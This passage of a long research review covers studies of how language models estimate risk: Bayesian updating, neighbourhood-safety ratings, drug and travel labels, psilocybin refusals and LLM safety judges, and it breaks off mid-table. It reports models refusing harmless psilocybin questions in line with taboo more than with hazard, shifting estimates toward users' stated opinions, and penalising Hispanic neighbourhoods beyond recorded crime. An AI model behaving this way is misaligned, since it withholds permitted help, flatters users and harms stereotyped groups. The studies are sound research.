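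Suppose a model estimates that the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor, and that 60% of doctors and 15% of nurses perform surgery. If the man operated, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that he is the doctor. If the woman operated, it gives only a 63% probability that she is the doctor, because her initial probability was 30%.

Neither model gave figures like these. Claude said in all 420 trials that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o said so in 99.3% of its trials. The average estimates were:

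| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the man is the doctor, before the news about surgery | 69–70% | 72–73% | 64–65% |
| Share of answers saying that no nurses perform surgery | 35% | 99% | 100% |
| Man operated: stated chance that he is the doctor | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| The same chance by Bayes' rule | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman operated: stated chance that she is the doctor | 78% | 95% | 99% |
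| The same chance by Bayes' rule | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models came close to Bayes' rule, though more rigidly than people did. The models' answers were only a few points too low, which shows that they could draw the right conclusion from decisive evidence. But the experiment reveals little about how they weigh a base rate against weaker evidence, as the medical test requires. If no nurse ever operates, anyone who has operated must be the doctor, so the base rate doesn't affect the answer. Without the information that more doctors are men, a model would still reach 100%.

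A second version of the task, about a pilot and a flight attendant, suggests that GPT-4o sometimes gave the base rate too much weight. The evidence was that one of the two had talked to air traffic control. In all the trials where the woman had done so, GPT-4o put the share of flight attendants who talk to air traffic control at zero, so by Bayes' rule she was certain to be the pilot. Yet its average estimate of the probability that she was the pilot was 92%, compared with 98% for the man when he had talked to air traffic control.

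### The order of the questions

The base rates the models supplied were not stable. Claude's average estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 71% when the researchers first asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and 58% when they asked that later. After they told Claude about the surgery, it answered 100% in every trial where that question had come first, but its answers varied when the question came later.

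GPT-4o's first estimate hardly changed with the order in the hospital task but changed a lot in the airline task. Its median estimate of the probability that the man was the pilot was 95% in one order and 80% in the other, or odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, although the real numbers of male and female pilots had not changed.

The order also affected people in the hospital task, but not in the airline task. The result means that earlier questions in a conversation about a risk may alter the model's estimate of the base rate as well as its final answer. Asking for the base rate in a separate conversation, or supplying it from an official source, would avoid some of this effect.

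The models also had to answer in a fixed format with only numbers, so they couldn't write out a calculation. Reasoning models can, and arithmetic is unlikely to be their main difficulty. Vitali and Banaji note that language models have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But a model that can do the arithmetic may still not notice that a question calls for a base rate, especially when the question doesn't look like a probability exercise.

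### Condemning someone else's use of a base rate

In the other experiments, the models judged a person who had used a base rate. In one, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The model first agrees or disagrees, then rates the statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

GPT-4o and Claude always answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, as did 93% of people. People rated Person X 2.3 on average, while GPT-4o averaged 1.8 and Claude averaged 1.0, the lowest possible rating.

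Another experiment replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. People were less critical of Person X in these cases, and their ratings for the construction worker were not clearly negative. The models condemned the statement in all three cases.

The researchers also told the models they had up to 30 cents to share with Person X. Claude gave 15 cents every time Person X called the man and the woman equally likely, and nothing every time Person X favoured the man. People also gave less when Person X favoured the man, an average of 4 cents instead of 10. GPT-4o gave about 14 cents even though it had rated the statement harshly, so a model's rating doesn't always predict how it will act.

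The last experiment combined both tasks in one conversation. Each model first did the pilot and flight attendant problem, and both started with a high probability that the man was the pilot. After some unrelated trivia questions, each model judged Person X's statement about doctors. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Claude gave the lowest rating for fairness and justness in all 840 of its conversations.

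Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used a sex difference in their own estimates, then condemned Person X for doing the same. They consider that a model might have read Person X as prejudiced rather than as reasoning from statistics, but argue that its verdict still contradicts its earlier answer.

Another objection is that a low accuracy rating for Person X is correct given the models' own figures. In the hospital task, the models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, a man and a woman who have both operated are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. This objection applies less well to the experiment with other jobs. Plenty of people who are not construction workers have poured concrete, so the share of men in the trade does affect the probability, yet the models still condemned the person who said so.

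A model can apply a base rate in its own estimate and still condemn its use where a social norm is at stake. For example, if an insurer asks a model to review a report that gives different accident risks for men and women, the model might rate the report as unfair and inaccurate even if it would give similar figures when asked directly. The low rating would then not be evidence that the figures were wrong.

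### When the model supplies every probability

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions where the evidence is rarely decisive. The models predicted how a negotiation or other conversation would end, or judged whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable. For each case, a model stated the probability of an outcome before and after seeing a new piece of evidence. It also stated how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. The researchers then compared the model's updated probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own figures.

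The typical gap, measured in a way that gives extra weight to large errors, was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 26 for Microsoft's Phi-4, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45 for Mistral 7B. These gaps are much larger than the ones Vitali and Banaji found, probably in part because the surgery evidence made the correct answer easy to reach. The two studies also used different models and subjects, so their results aren't directly comparable.

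Changing the form of the question could increase the error. When the researchers asked how many times out of ten each model would predict the outcome, the gap rose to 42 points for GPT-4o mini and 50 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

All six models in the main comparison also moved their estimates towards an opinion the user stated. An opinion can be real evidence, so the researchers included a version that attributed the same belief to someone else. The models' estimates moved further when the belief was the user's. If this carries over to questions about danger, a user who writes "I believe this operation is dangerous" may get a higher risk estimate than one who asks neutrally.

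A model can also apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be wrong because it starts from the wrong base rate. In the medical test, if it assumes that 10% of people have the disease when the true share is 1%, it will answer 53% instead of 9%. The wrong base rates that Ren and colleagues found would lead to errors like this, and supplying the correct base rate should help most in such cases. The supplied figure can also be a record of local danger, such as the area's crime percentile that one experiment gave a model.

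A user who learns the true base rate afterwards can correct the answer without asking the model again. Atwell and colleagues use a formula that multiplies the odds of the model's answer by the ratio of the correct base-rate odds to the assumed ones. In the example, an answer of 53% has odds of 10 to 9. The correct odds of disease are 1 to 99 and the model assumed 1 to 9, so the answer's odds shrink by a factor of 11 to 10 to 99, or 9%. The correction is exact only if the model updated by Bayes' rule, but the researchers report that their version of it significantly reduced the models' inconsistency.

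### Training models to update

Atwell and colleagues also tried to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to update better. In one method, they selected the 600 answers closest to what Bayes' rule gave for the model's own figures, 200 from each set of questions, and trained the model on them. In the other, they trained it on pairs of answers, with the more consistent one marked as better. Neither method requires the true probability.

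The researchers report significant reductions both in inconsistency and in the tendency to follow the user. Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how far an opinion moved the model's answers, measured as the change in the logarithm of the odds, where 0 means no change:

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Effect of someone else's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
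| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Trained on consistent answers | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Training on consistent answers removed most of the user's special influence but made the model much more responsive to other people's opinions. When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, its answers moved further overall than the untrained model's (0.77 compared with 0.51). Training on pairs reduced the overall movement whether they asked once or five times.

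These methods reward answers that are consistent with the model's own figures rather than with recorded frequencies. A model that gives a rare disease a high base rate could still score perfectly, so the training could improve a risk estimate only if the base rate is already right or is supplied from outside the model.

The researchers also drew the training examples from the same three question sets they used to test the model, so the results don't show whether the gain would carry over to a medical test or an accident rate. Atwell and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian calculation. The benefit appeared to extend to tasks outside the training. Because its examples are correct predictions, this method could teach a model to update from evidence as well as to be consistent, but the model would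 still need an accurate base rate to start from.

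## Neighbourhood safety experiments: recorded crime against reputation

Most large cities have neighbourhoods with a reputation for being dangerous, but only some of these have a lot of recorded crime. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a model's risk judgements follow recorded crime or reputation. In the United States, a neighbourhood's reputation can also depend on its residents' race or ethnicity, and researchers can use census data to check whether a model's ratings do too.

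### How people judge crime where they live

Sociologists first ran this kind of test on people. Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, matched surveys of residents in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore with census data and police statistics. Residents perceived more crime where young Black men made up a larger share of the population, even after the researchers controlled for measured crime. UW–Madison (2002), where both researchers then worked, reported that this share matched residents' perceptions more closely than actual crime rates did.

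A later study, *Race and Biases in Perceptions of the Risk of Criminal Victimization* (Quillian and Pager, 2007), compared people's estimates of their risk of robbery with the robberies they reported, using a US telephone survey that ran from 1994 to 2002. On average, respondents put their chance of being robbed in the next 12 months at 15.1%, but only 1.2% said they had been robbed in the previous 12 months. They were nearly right about their risk of losing their jobs, with an average estimate of 14.5% and an actual rate of 12.9%.

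Difficulty with small numbers doesn't explain why people overestimate crime. The researchers considered this explanation because the average estimates for all the events in the survey were close to 15%, and they tested it by comparing groups with similar actual risks. White graduates had a 7% to 10% chance of losing their job or health insurance, and their estimates were off by about two percentage points. Non-white respondents with no more than a high school education had a burglary rate of about 8% but estimated 22%.

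Estimates of burglary risk also rose with the share of Black residents in the respondent's postal area. Actual burglary did too, but that link fell almost to zero once the researchers accounted for income, population density and other features of the area.

People might use race in such estimates because they don't know the local crime rate and race is statistically linked to it. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it can make an estimate more accurate whether or not it is fair. Or people might exaggerate the link, which sociologists call stereotype amplification. Quillian and Pager argue that their results support amplification.

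### Separating a name from a place

A language model could judge a neighbourhood's safety from recorded crime or from reputation, since it learns from text by people who do either. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, tested seven instruction-tuned models on 77 neighbourhoods in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles. They asked each model how safe it is to walk alone at night in a given place and told it to reply with a single whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe).

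The researchers always gave the city, and identified each place by its name, its latitude and longitude, or both. The coordinates identify the same place without the name associated with its reputation. If a model had learned where crime happens and could interpret coordinates, its ratings should vary in a similar way in all three versions. If it relied on what people write about a name, its ratings should differ between neighbourhoods only when the name was given.

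To get a finer measure than whole numbers, Nguyen and Lin averaged the ten possible answers, weighting each by its token probability. For example, if a model gave "3" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4, the rating would be 3.4. They then compared the ratings with police records of violent crime per 1,000 residents since 2020.

In the table below, the spread is the standard deviation of a model's ratings across the city's neighbourhoods. The rank correlation compares the order of the ratings with the order of the crime rates. It is −1 if the rating always falls as crime rises, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A later paragraph explains the last column.

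| Model | Spread in Chicago, coordinates only | Spread in Chicago, name only | Rank correlation with crime, Chicago | Rank correlation with crime, Los Angeles | Rating gap in matched pairs, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.58 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.06 | 1.15 | −0.51 | −0.38 | −1.24 |
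| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.92 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 1.49 | −0.80 | −0.73 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.12 | 1.67 | −0.78 | −0.70 | −2.30 |

Without the names, six of the seven models gave nearly every Chicago neighbourhood the same rating. Only GPT-4o made much use of the coordinates, although GPT-4o mini used them somewhat more in Los Angeles, where its ratings had a spread of 0.40.

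When given neighbourhood names, every model tended to rate Chicago's high-crime neighbourhoods as less safe, and all but Qwen2.5 7B clearly did the same in Los Angeles. The names therefore gave the models information about crime. Nguyen and Lin call this calibration, but a rank correlation measures only how accurately the models ranked the neighbourhoods.

### Why the study needed Los Angeles

In Chicago, adding the name lowered all seven models' ratings more for neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents. But that share has a correlation of 0.75 with the violent crime rate there, so a model that responded only to crime would produce nearly the same ratings as one that responded only to race.

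When the researchers controlled for crime and income, the effect of race was close to zero or uncertain in six of the seven models, and only GPT-4o showed a clear penalty. They also tried to pair neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but very different shares of Black residents, but Chicago is so segregated that they found only eight close pairs. In those pairs, three models rated the neighbourhoods with more Black residents slightly higher on average, and no model's gap was statistically clear. The Chicago results alone therefore neither establish nor rule out that the models penalise Black neighbourhoods beyond what crime would justify.

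In Los Angeles, the share of Hispanic residents ranges from 4% to 92% across neighbourhoods and is much less closely tied to crime. All seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe, even after controls for crime and income.

Nguyen and Lin illustrate the size of the effect with two imaginary Los Angeles neighbourhoods that have the same crime rate and average household income. In one, 11% of residents are Hispanic, and in the other, 78%. According to their regression, GPT-4o mini would rate the more Hispanic neighbourhood 1.14 points lower. The difference in crime alone between the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods changes the model's ratings by about the same amount.

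The matched pairs gave a similar result. The researchers found 28 pairs in which one neighbourhood was at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%, with violent crime rates that differed by about 9 per 1,000 residents on average. GPT-4o mini rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood 1.19 points lower on average. The table shows the gap for every model. For six of the models, the gap disappeared when the question gave only coordinates. The pairs aren't matched on income, so the regression is still needed to rule out a penalty for poverty alone.

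The effect also does not seem to come from how well known a neighbourhood is. Nguyen and Lin counted each name's Wikipedia page views and its appearances in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Controlling for both left GPT-4o mini's penalty in Los Angeles almost unchanged. This suggests that the penalty depends more on what people write about a neighbourhood than on how often they mention it.

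### Crime that the police don't record

All of this depends on police records, and a high recorded rate can partly reflect policing, because police find more drug offences and trespassing where they send more officers. To test whether the models had picked up this pattern, Nguyen and Lin compared these offences with homicide, which police nearly always record. The models' ratings followed the homicide rate, and adding the other offences explained almost nothing more. The two rates are hard to separate in Chicago but nearly independent in Los Angeles, where the result held for all seven models. However, the Los Angeles data leave out drug offences, so trespassing makes up most of that comparison.

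Quillian and Pager warn that under-reporting may vary with a neighbourhood's racial composition, because people in many minority communities distrust the police. If residents of heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods report fewer assaults and robberies, part of the models' penalty could reflect crime missing from the record. The homicide comparison shows which recorded crimes the ratings follow, but not how much of the penalty would remain if every crime were recorded.

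### Inference or stereotype

A penalty that remains after controlling for crime could also come from reasonable estimates based on incomplete information. A statistician who knew the crime rates of Los Angeles neighbourhoods only roughly could improve her estimates by using the share of Hispanic residents, if that share correlated even weakly with crime. She would then rate two neighbourhoods with different shares differently even if their true crime rates were identical, because she wouldn't know that they were. A model with incomplete knowledge of the city might do the same.

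This explanation would justify only a modest adjustment where the link with crime is weak, but GPT-4o mini's gap of 1.14 points is hard to call modest. It also predicts that once the statistician learns the true crime rates, she has no further reason to use ethnicity as a clue to them.

Nguyen and Lin tested this on GPT-4o mini by adding each neighbourhood's true crime percentile within the city to the question. They then measured how closely the drop in rating caused by the name followed the share of the minority group. In Chicago, the correlation with the share of Black residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the share of Hispanic residents strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68. GPT-4o mini still gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with a larger share of Hispanic residents after the researchers controlled for the crime percentile in the question.

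This is the study's best evidence that the model uses a stereotype rather than filling a gap in its knowledge. However, the correlations measure how consistently the penalty follows ethnicity, not how large it is, so the crime figure may have made the penalty smaller without making it less consistent. The safety of a night walk also depends on things a crime percentile doesn't measure, such as lighting and the number of people on the street. A model could reasonably keep using the name as a clue to these, but that would explain the result only if they also varied with the share of Hispanic residents.

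### Moving a name to the other city

In another experiment with GPT-4o mini, Nguyen and Lin attached each neighbourhood name to the wrong city, asking, for example, about Chicago's Englewood as if it were in Los Angeles. The ratings barely changed, and their rank correlation with the original ratings was 0.89 both for Chicago names moved to Los Angeles and for the reverse. The new ratings still followed crime in the neighbourhoods' real cities, with correlations of −0.69 for Chicago names and −0.41 for Los Angeles names. The model also still gave lower ratings to the moved Los Angeles names when the real neighbourhoods had more Hispanic residents.

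Nguyen and Lin conclude that the rating is attached to the name, not the place. The result shows that the city in the question had little influence. But a well-informed person asked about Englewood in Los Angeles might assume that the questioner had confused the cities and answer about the real Englewood. If GPT-4o mini did something similar, its ratings could still be based on facts about the real place. Invented names would avoid this problem, but a model has no crime record or reputation to recall for them, so they couldn't show which of the two it uses.

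### What hiding the name removes

To avoid the stereotype, a developer might send only coordinates instead of neighbourhood names. For six of the seven models, this would remove the gap between the matched pairs. It would also remove almost all the useful information, because these models give nearly the same rating everywhere when given only coordinates. A walking app built on one of them couldn't help anyone choose a route.

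GPT-4o is a partial exception. In Los Angeles, when it was given only coordinates instead of names, the spread of its ratings fell from 1.41 to 0.91 and its gap in the matched pairs fell from 1.87 points to 0.34. It kept about two-thirds of the variation but less than a fifth of the gap. If the remaining variation follows crime well, replacing names with coordinates might reduce the stereotype in larger models without losing too much useful variation. But one model is too little evidence to rely on, and GPT-4o still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods lower.

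Choosing a more knowledgeable model doesn't seem to help. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 ranked neighbourhoods by crime better than the other models in both cities, but also had the two widest gaps in the matched pairs. Nguyen and Lin tested knowledge separately by checking whether each model could tell real neighbourhood names from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights", and whether it knew which part of the city a neighbourhood was in. Models that did better on these tests tended to show a stronger link between the effect of the name and the share of the minority group.

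Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model has to tell neighbourhoods apart before it can treat them differently. With only seven models, most of the correlations were statistically uncertain. The results give no reason to expect the stereotype to disappear as models learn more, but they don't show that it will keep growing.

### What a rating from 1 to 10 leaves out

A neighbourhood has no known correct rating, because a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular number of robberies. The experiment can therefore show that a model rates one neighbourhood too low relative to another, but not that it overstates the danger of the whole city. The telephone survey could show that kind of error because it asked for a percentage.

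The ratings may not depend on what the person is doing. Nguyen and Lin repeated their experiment with ten versions of the question, and the main pattern was stable in most models. GPT-4o mini gave Englewood a 3 in the original question, in a version about a child walking, and in one about renting a home. This is only one neighbourhood, but walking and renting expose people to very different risks, so the identical ratings look more like a general judgement of the area than estimates of particular risks.

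The crime rate used for comparison counts violent crimes per resident at any hour, including violence between partners at home, so it doesn't measure the risk of a walk either. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 residents and 50 street robberies a year at night, but people take a million night walks in one and 250,000 in the other. Their crime rates are the same, but the risk of robbery per walk is 50 in a million in the first and 200 in a million in the second. A model that rated the second neighbourhood as less safe would be right, but the study would count the difference as an error.

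This problem could affect the Los Angeles result if heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods have more or fewer people on the street at night than others with the same crime rate. The difference would have to be large and consistent to explain the gaps, but police and census data can't rule it out.

Because the model must reply with one number and nothing else, it also can't write out any calculation. If it could, it might recall an actual crime figure and work from that, or it might recall the reputation and explain it at greater length. The study can't show which is more likely. The experiment that supplied the crime percentile comes closest to retrieval, in which a model looks up information before answering. A real search could return the type, time and place of each offence, allowing a much better estimate of the risk to someone walking.

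Nguyen and Lin needed the probability of every possible rating, so they could only use models whose providers reveal these probabilities. Four of their seven models are small and open, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and only DeepSeek V4 is from 2026. DeepSeek V4 had the widest gap, so the penalty isn't limited to old models. But the experiments with the moved names and the crime percentile used only GPT-4o mini, and newer models may respond differently to a figure in the question.

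In ordinary use, chatbots usually give longer and more cautious answers than a single number. Kerche, Zook and Graham also ruled out longer, cautious answers in *The silicon gaze*. They sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions that required it to choose between two places, such as which of two countries is safer. The model still often refused or gave inconsistent answers when asked where people are lazier or more stupid, but it did so much less often when asked about safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid insulting individuals but not to avoid judging whole societies.

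If they are right, a model that won't say anything rude about a neighbourhood's residents may still readily call the neighbourhood dangerous. Kerche and colleagues didn't compare the answers with recorded statistics, so we can't tell from their study which of the safety rankings are wrong. A rating can also be accurate despite its crude format. The best ratings in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* had a rank correlation of 0.89 with real data, although the models favoured richer places on subjective topics such as morality.

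### When human perception is the right answer

Some researchers compare models with people's sense of safety instead of with crime. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) points out that people avoid streets or cancel journeys because of how a place feels, and that victims often don't report violence against women and girls. It therefore treats perceived safety as a useful measure for choosing walking routes and recorded crime as a poor one.

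*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (Beneduce, Lepri and Luca, 2025) used this kind of measure to test four models that can interpret images, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The models labelled 1,530 street photographs from 56 cities as safe or unsafe. The correct answers came from online volunteers, who had compared photographs in pairs and picked the safer-looking one. The researchers turned these votes into a score for each photograph and labelled the lower-scoring half unsafe.

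The models labelled between 5.5% and 24.9% of the photographs unsafe, compared with 51% in the volunteers' data. The 51% comes from splitting the photographs at the middle score. The volunteers judged those streets only to be less safe than the rest, and nobody told the models where the dividing line was. Beneduce and colleagues describe the difference as a bias towards "safe", but it doesn't show that the models underestimate danger.

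The main accuracy score has a similar weakness. It combines the share of safe photographs that a model labelled safe with the share of its "safe" labels that were correct. The models scored between 65% and 69%, while labelling every photograph safe would score about 66% on the whole set. The researchers averaged scores by city, which would change that 66% somewhat.

The comparison between cities is more informative. Cities with more photographs in the volunteers' unsafe half also received more "unsafe" labels from the models, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.71. But the models' labels differed too little between cities. When a city's share of unsafe photographs was 10 percentage points higher, the models' share was only about 2 to 6 points higher. Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar compression in people's estimates of deaths, though Beneduce and colleagues note that random error in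 the volunteers' data could produce part of the compression in the models' results.

These results are compatible with the penalty that Nguyen and Lin found, because the Los Angeles study measured accuracy against recorded crime and the photograph study measured it against volunteers' votes. A model that copied a widespread prejudice would lose accuracy against the crime record but gain it against the votes of any volunteers who shared the prejudice. The volunteers came mainly from richer countries and judged streets around the world, so their votes may differ from the views of the people who live there.

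In another part of the study, the models were told to judge the same photographs as a particular kind of person. GPT-5.1 labelled 24.5% of the photographs unsafe when answering as a man, 46.5% as a woman, and 18.8% without a persona. For all four models, the answers given without a persona agreed more closely with those given as a man than with those given as a woman. GPT-5.1 also labelled more photographs unsafe as a Black person (29.2%) than as a white person (21.3%).

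Personas can differ without either being wrong. A woman's risk of a particular crime should be estimated from different statistics than a man's, and women may also feel less safe than men in the same street. The volunteers' votes on these photographs aren't broken down by sex or race, so Beneduce and colleagues can't tell whether the personas match how real groups feel or exaggerate the differences between those groups.

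When the models explained their labels, they linked "unsafe" with disrepair, poor lighting and empty streets. Such features may affect fear and the risk of crime to different degrees. *Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) estimates separately how features such as abandoned buildings affect people's sense of danger and actual crime. Researchers could add local crime records to the photographs to test whether a model reacts to features that predict crime or to those that only look threatening.

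## Tests with policy labels: legal status, official warnings and written rules

Governments decide a drug's legal class and a country's travel warning, and AI developers write rules about which requests their systems should refuse. These policy labels are formal decisions, unlike a neighbourhood's reputation, and can appear in a language model's training text, a user's question or the model's instructions. Drug classes and travel warnings sometimes don't match measured harm, and these mismatches could show whether a model's risk estimates follow the label or the harm.

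### Drug laws and drug harms

UK law sorts illegal drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports a one-day workshop in which members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, including two invited specialists, scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people.

On a scale from 0 to 100, alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack cocaine 54. Magic mushrooms scored lowest, at 6. Alcohol is legal, while mushrooms, heroin and crack are all Class A drugs. A model that rated drugs by their legal class would therefore give mushrooms and heroin the same score, and alcohol a lower one.

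These scores are expert judgements of total harm, not of risk per use. They cover effects such as crime and economic cost, and a drug can score highly because many people take it. Harm to other people accounted for 46 of alcohol's 72 points. A model asked for deaths per million uses could put heroin far above alcohol without contradicting the experts.

### Travel warnings and deaths abroad

Researchers can compare travel warnings with death counts. Greenleigh (2017), on the blog of the data-sharing company data.world, counted the US State Department's warnings for each country between October 2009 and June 2016, excluding those for natural disasters. Greenleigh compared these counts with the number of Americans killed in each country by homicide, execution or terrorism per 100,000 American travellers.

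The correlation between death rates and warnings was 0.56, so countries with higher death rates tended to get more warnings, but the death rate accounted for only about 31% of the variation in warnings (0.56 squared). Belize, Guyana and Guatemala had relatively high death rates and no warnings, while Israel, Turkey and Saudi Arabia had many warnings and relatively low death rates.

Other writers describe the relationship as weaker. Cornell and Haghani (2025), in *Why does the US still have a Level 1 travel advisory warning*, call the correlation for 2009 to 2016 weak. So does Islands' *How Accurate Are US State Department Travel Advisories?*, which attributes the finding to the *Journal of Tourism Research*. The source is probably Beshay's *Travel Warnings Versus Actual Travel Danger* (2017). Both articles refer to the number of Americans killed, not the rate per traveller. This may explain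 the difference, since Mexico had half of the 1,356 killings in Greenleigh's data, but far more Americans visit it than any other country.

Greenleigh's rates are also flawed, because the deaths include Americans who live abroad but the number of travellers doesn't measure how many live there. Warnings may also prevent some deaths by making visitors more careful, so a low death rate doesn't prove that a warning was unnecessary. Warnings don't seem to deter many people from travelling. In the six months after a warning, travel changed by 10% or more in only five of the 16 countries examined, and in three of those it rose.

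Officials also consider more than how often visitors are harmed. The US public health agency, the CDC, describes four advisory levels, from "exercise normal precautions" to "do not travel". It notes that the State Department also warns people away from places where it can do little to help them. According to the description of the U.S. Department of State's *Travel Warnings* dataset, the department issues an advisory when an embassy closes or loses staff. An embassy may close because a country has become more dangerous, but a closure for budget reasons would leave travellers with less help without making an attack more likely.

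The same travel advice level also covers very different dangers. Cornell and Haghani point out that in 2025 Australia put France at Level 2 because of terrorism, the same level as Saudi Arabia. It also put the United Kingdom at Level 2 and the United States at Level 1, although the United Kingdom has less crime. A model therefore can't infer a rate from the level alone.

### When a label is evidence

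Using a policy label to estimate risk can be reasonable. Suppose half of all new substances cause 1 death per million uses and the other half cause 100. The authorities ban 80% of the more dangerous substances and 20% of the safer ones. If all we know about a substance is that it is banned, there is an 80% chance that it is one of the more dangerous ones. The best estimate of its risk is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1, or about 80 deaths per million uses. For a legal substance, the same calculation gives about 21.

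The label matters less as the record improves, and it stops mattering when the rate is known:

| What is known besides the label | Best estimate if legal (deaths per million uses) | Best estimate if banned (deaths per million uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 80 |
| No deaths in 1,000 uses | 19 | 79 |
| The rate is 1 per million | 1 | 1 |
| The rate is 100 per million | 100 | 100 |

A thousand uses without a death hardly change the estimate, because even the more dangerous substance would usually cause no deaths in so few uses. A model that still relied on the label would be reasoning well. But if the question gives a reliable rate for the right group of users, the label adds no information about the risk, and a model that changes its estimate because of the label makes an error.

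However, a ban can change the risk itself. Buyers of an illegal drug may not know its strength or what else is in it, so a death rate recorded while the drug was legal may understate the risk after a ban. A model would be right to raise its estimate for this reason. A fair test must state that the rate comes from people using the substance under its present legal status.

A refusal to help is not an estimate of risk. A pharmacist who won't sell a medicine without a prescription may still believe it is very safe for that customer. Similarly, a model may decline to explain how to grow an illegal mushroom because its developer doesn't want it to help people break the law. That may be the correct policy, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model would estimate the mushroom's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

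### Refusals about psilocybin

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small project, compared small models' refusals of questions about psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, with their refusals of questions about hazardous biology. Psilocybin is in Schedule I, the most restricted category in US federal drug law, but the US Food and Drug Administration has also given it Breakthrough Therapy status as a possible treatment for depression. If refusals depended on how severe the hazard is, models should refuse questions about dangerous biology more often than questions about psilocybin.

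The shares of questions that each model refused were:

| Model | Psilocybin pharmacology | Psilocybin cultivation | Hazard-adjacent biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (two runs) | 0% and 25% | 25% and 50% | 0% in both |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Only Gemma refused questions about psilocybin more often than questions about hazardous biology. DeLeeuw suggests that refusals in some models follow legality and cultural taboo more than biological hazard. Gemma refused 0% of the hazardous biology questions, but it gave evasive replies instead of answering, and the project counted those separately. On another set of 100 hazard-adjacent prompts, it refused 67%.

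Cannabis and psilocybin are both in Schedule I, but the refusal rate for growing cannabis was 0%, compared with 33% for psilocybin, so the legal label alone doesn't explain the difference. Many US states have legalised cannabis, and people write about it as an ordinary product, so either state law or reputation could explain the gap. The gap could also be due to chance, because each percentage comes from only three or four prompts, and 33% of three prompts is a single refusal.

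DeLeeuw built the project in one weekend and describes the results for individual drugs as pilot findings. The models have between one and two billion parameters, far fewer than those behind the main commercial chatbots. The project is therefore weak evidence about refusals. It provides no evidence about whether the models would rate psilocybin as dangerous, because none of them had to estimate a risk.

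### Safety judges and reworded policies

Developers also use language models as safety judges. The judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, such as the messages it sent and the files it changed, and labels the behaviour safe or unsafe. A judge is supposed to follow the policy, so some verdicts should change when the rules change, but none should change when the same rules are only reworded.

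In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change on records from two collections of agent behaviour. They had another model reword a policy without changing its meaning, by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the start. Three people then checked that each version kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and risk threshold.

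The researchers gave each judge the identical question three times to measure how much its answers varied without any rewording, then subtracted that variation from the changes they saw after rewording. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same dangers, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Extra verdict changes, all equivalent rewordings (percentage points) | Extra verdict changes, exceptions moved (percentage points) | Verdict changes, strict to lenient policy |
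|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

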